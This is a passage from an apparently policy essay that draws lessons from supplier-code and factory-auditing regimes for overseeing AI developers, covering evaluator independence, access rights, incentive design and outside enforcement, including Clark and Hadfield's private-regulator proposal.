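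Governments may still lack the expertise. Clark and Hadfield compare the $16.5 billion that Google's parent company spent on research and development in 2017 with about $6 billion for the whole US National Science Foundation. By 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which is substantial for a public evaluator but small compared with the resources of a leading developer.

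Governments may also lack the will to regulate. Seidman described how governments that depended on foreign factories hesitated to regulate them. Clark and Hadfield similarly expected competition between countries to discourage AI regulation. A country able to control its developers may decide not to, for fear of falling behind a rival such as China.

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) argues that because ideal governance is out of reach, voluntary standards developed openly by many parties are the most promising "second-best" approach. It cites the success of standards for earlier digital technologies. But many technical standards let products work together, so a company gains customers by following them. It gets no such reward for following a safety standard that delays its product.

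The Apparel Industry Partnership also negotiated standards among many parties, but its companies stayed only on terms that drove the unions out. An AI standards body could have the same problem if it needed every leading developer to stay.

### Which lessons carry over

The lesson that inspectors should not depend on the companies they inspect carries over best to AI developers, because the evidence for it comes from several industries. In a two-year randomised trial that Raji and colleagues cite, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the companies they inspected. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. Factory auditors also recorded fewer violations when suppliers paid them, and an AI developer that pays for its own evaluation is in the same position as those suppliers.

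Besides fees, AI evaluators need developers' permission to examine the next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that needing this permission may discourage evaluators from publishing damaging findings. A charity could pay the fees instead but could not grant access, so evaluators also need a legal right to it. Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence for regularly replacing evaluators to keep them from growing too close to a company, partly because new teams lack the previous team's expertise. That loss would be serious in AI because there are so few specialists.

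The lesson that commercial incentives must match the code needs more adjustment to fit AI developers. Gap could reward or punish a supplier by changing how much it ordered, but no single customer has that power over a leading developer. A developer could tie managers' bonuses to safety targets, but managers with similar bonuses under the Sullivan Principles learned to aim for good grades. A penalty for reaching a danger threshold would give developers a reason to avoid finding out whether they had reached it. It would be better to penalise concealment and to apply the same costly safeguards to all leading developers, so that a careful one does not fall behind its competitors.

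The third lesson, that commitments need an outside enforcer, applies more strongly to AI policies than to ordinary supplier codes. The Alliance's brands suspended many factories without a binding agreement with unions, but they were punishing other companies. A developer's promise about its own conduct is more like a brand's duty to help make repairs affordable, which only the Accord allowed outsiders to enforce.

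Enforcement also requires clear duties. The unions that took brands to arbitration could point to hazards that inspectors had already identified. A court would find it much harder to decide whether a developer had kept a promise to hold risk at an "acceptable" level. If the law holds each company only to its own written promises, a company can protect itself by promising less.

Clark and Hadfield propose that the government set the results AI developers must achieve and require them to hire a private regulator. These regulators would compete for developers' business under government supervision. Developers could no longer set their own standards, but they could still look for a lenient regulator, as suppliers look for a lenient auditor. Clark and Hadfield recognise this danger and discuss earlier failures, including that of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Their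 scheme depends on the government being able to tell a good regulator from a lenient one, which is difficult while experts disagree about the tests. For now, an outside enforcer would do better to hold developers to duties it can verify, such as running the tests they promised, admitting evaluators and not punishing employees who speak to them.
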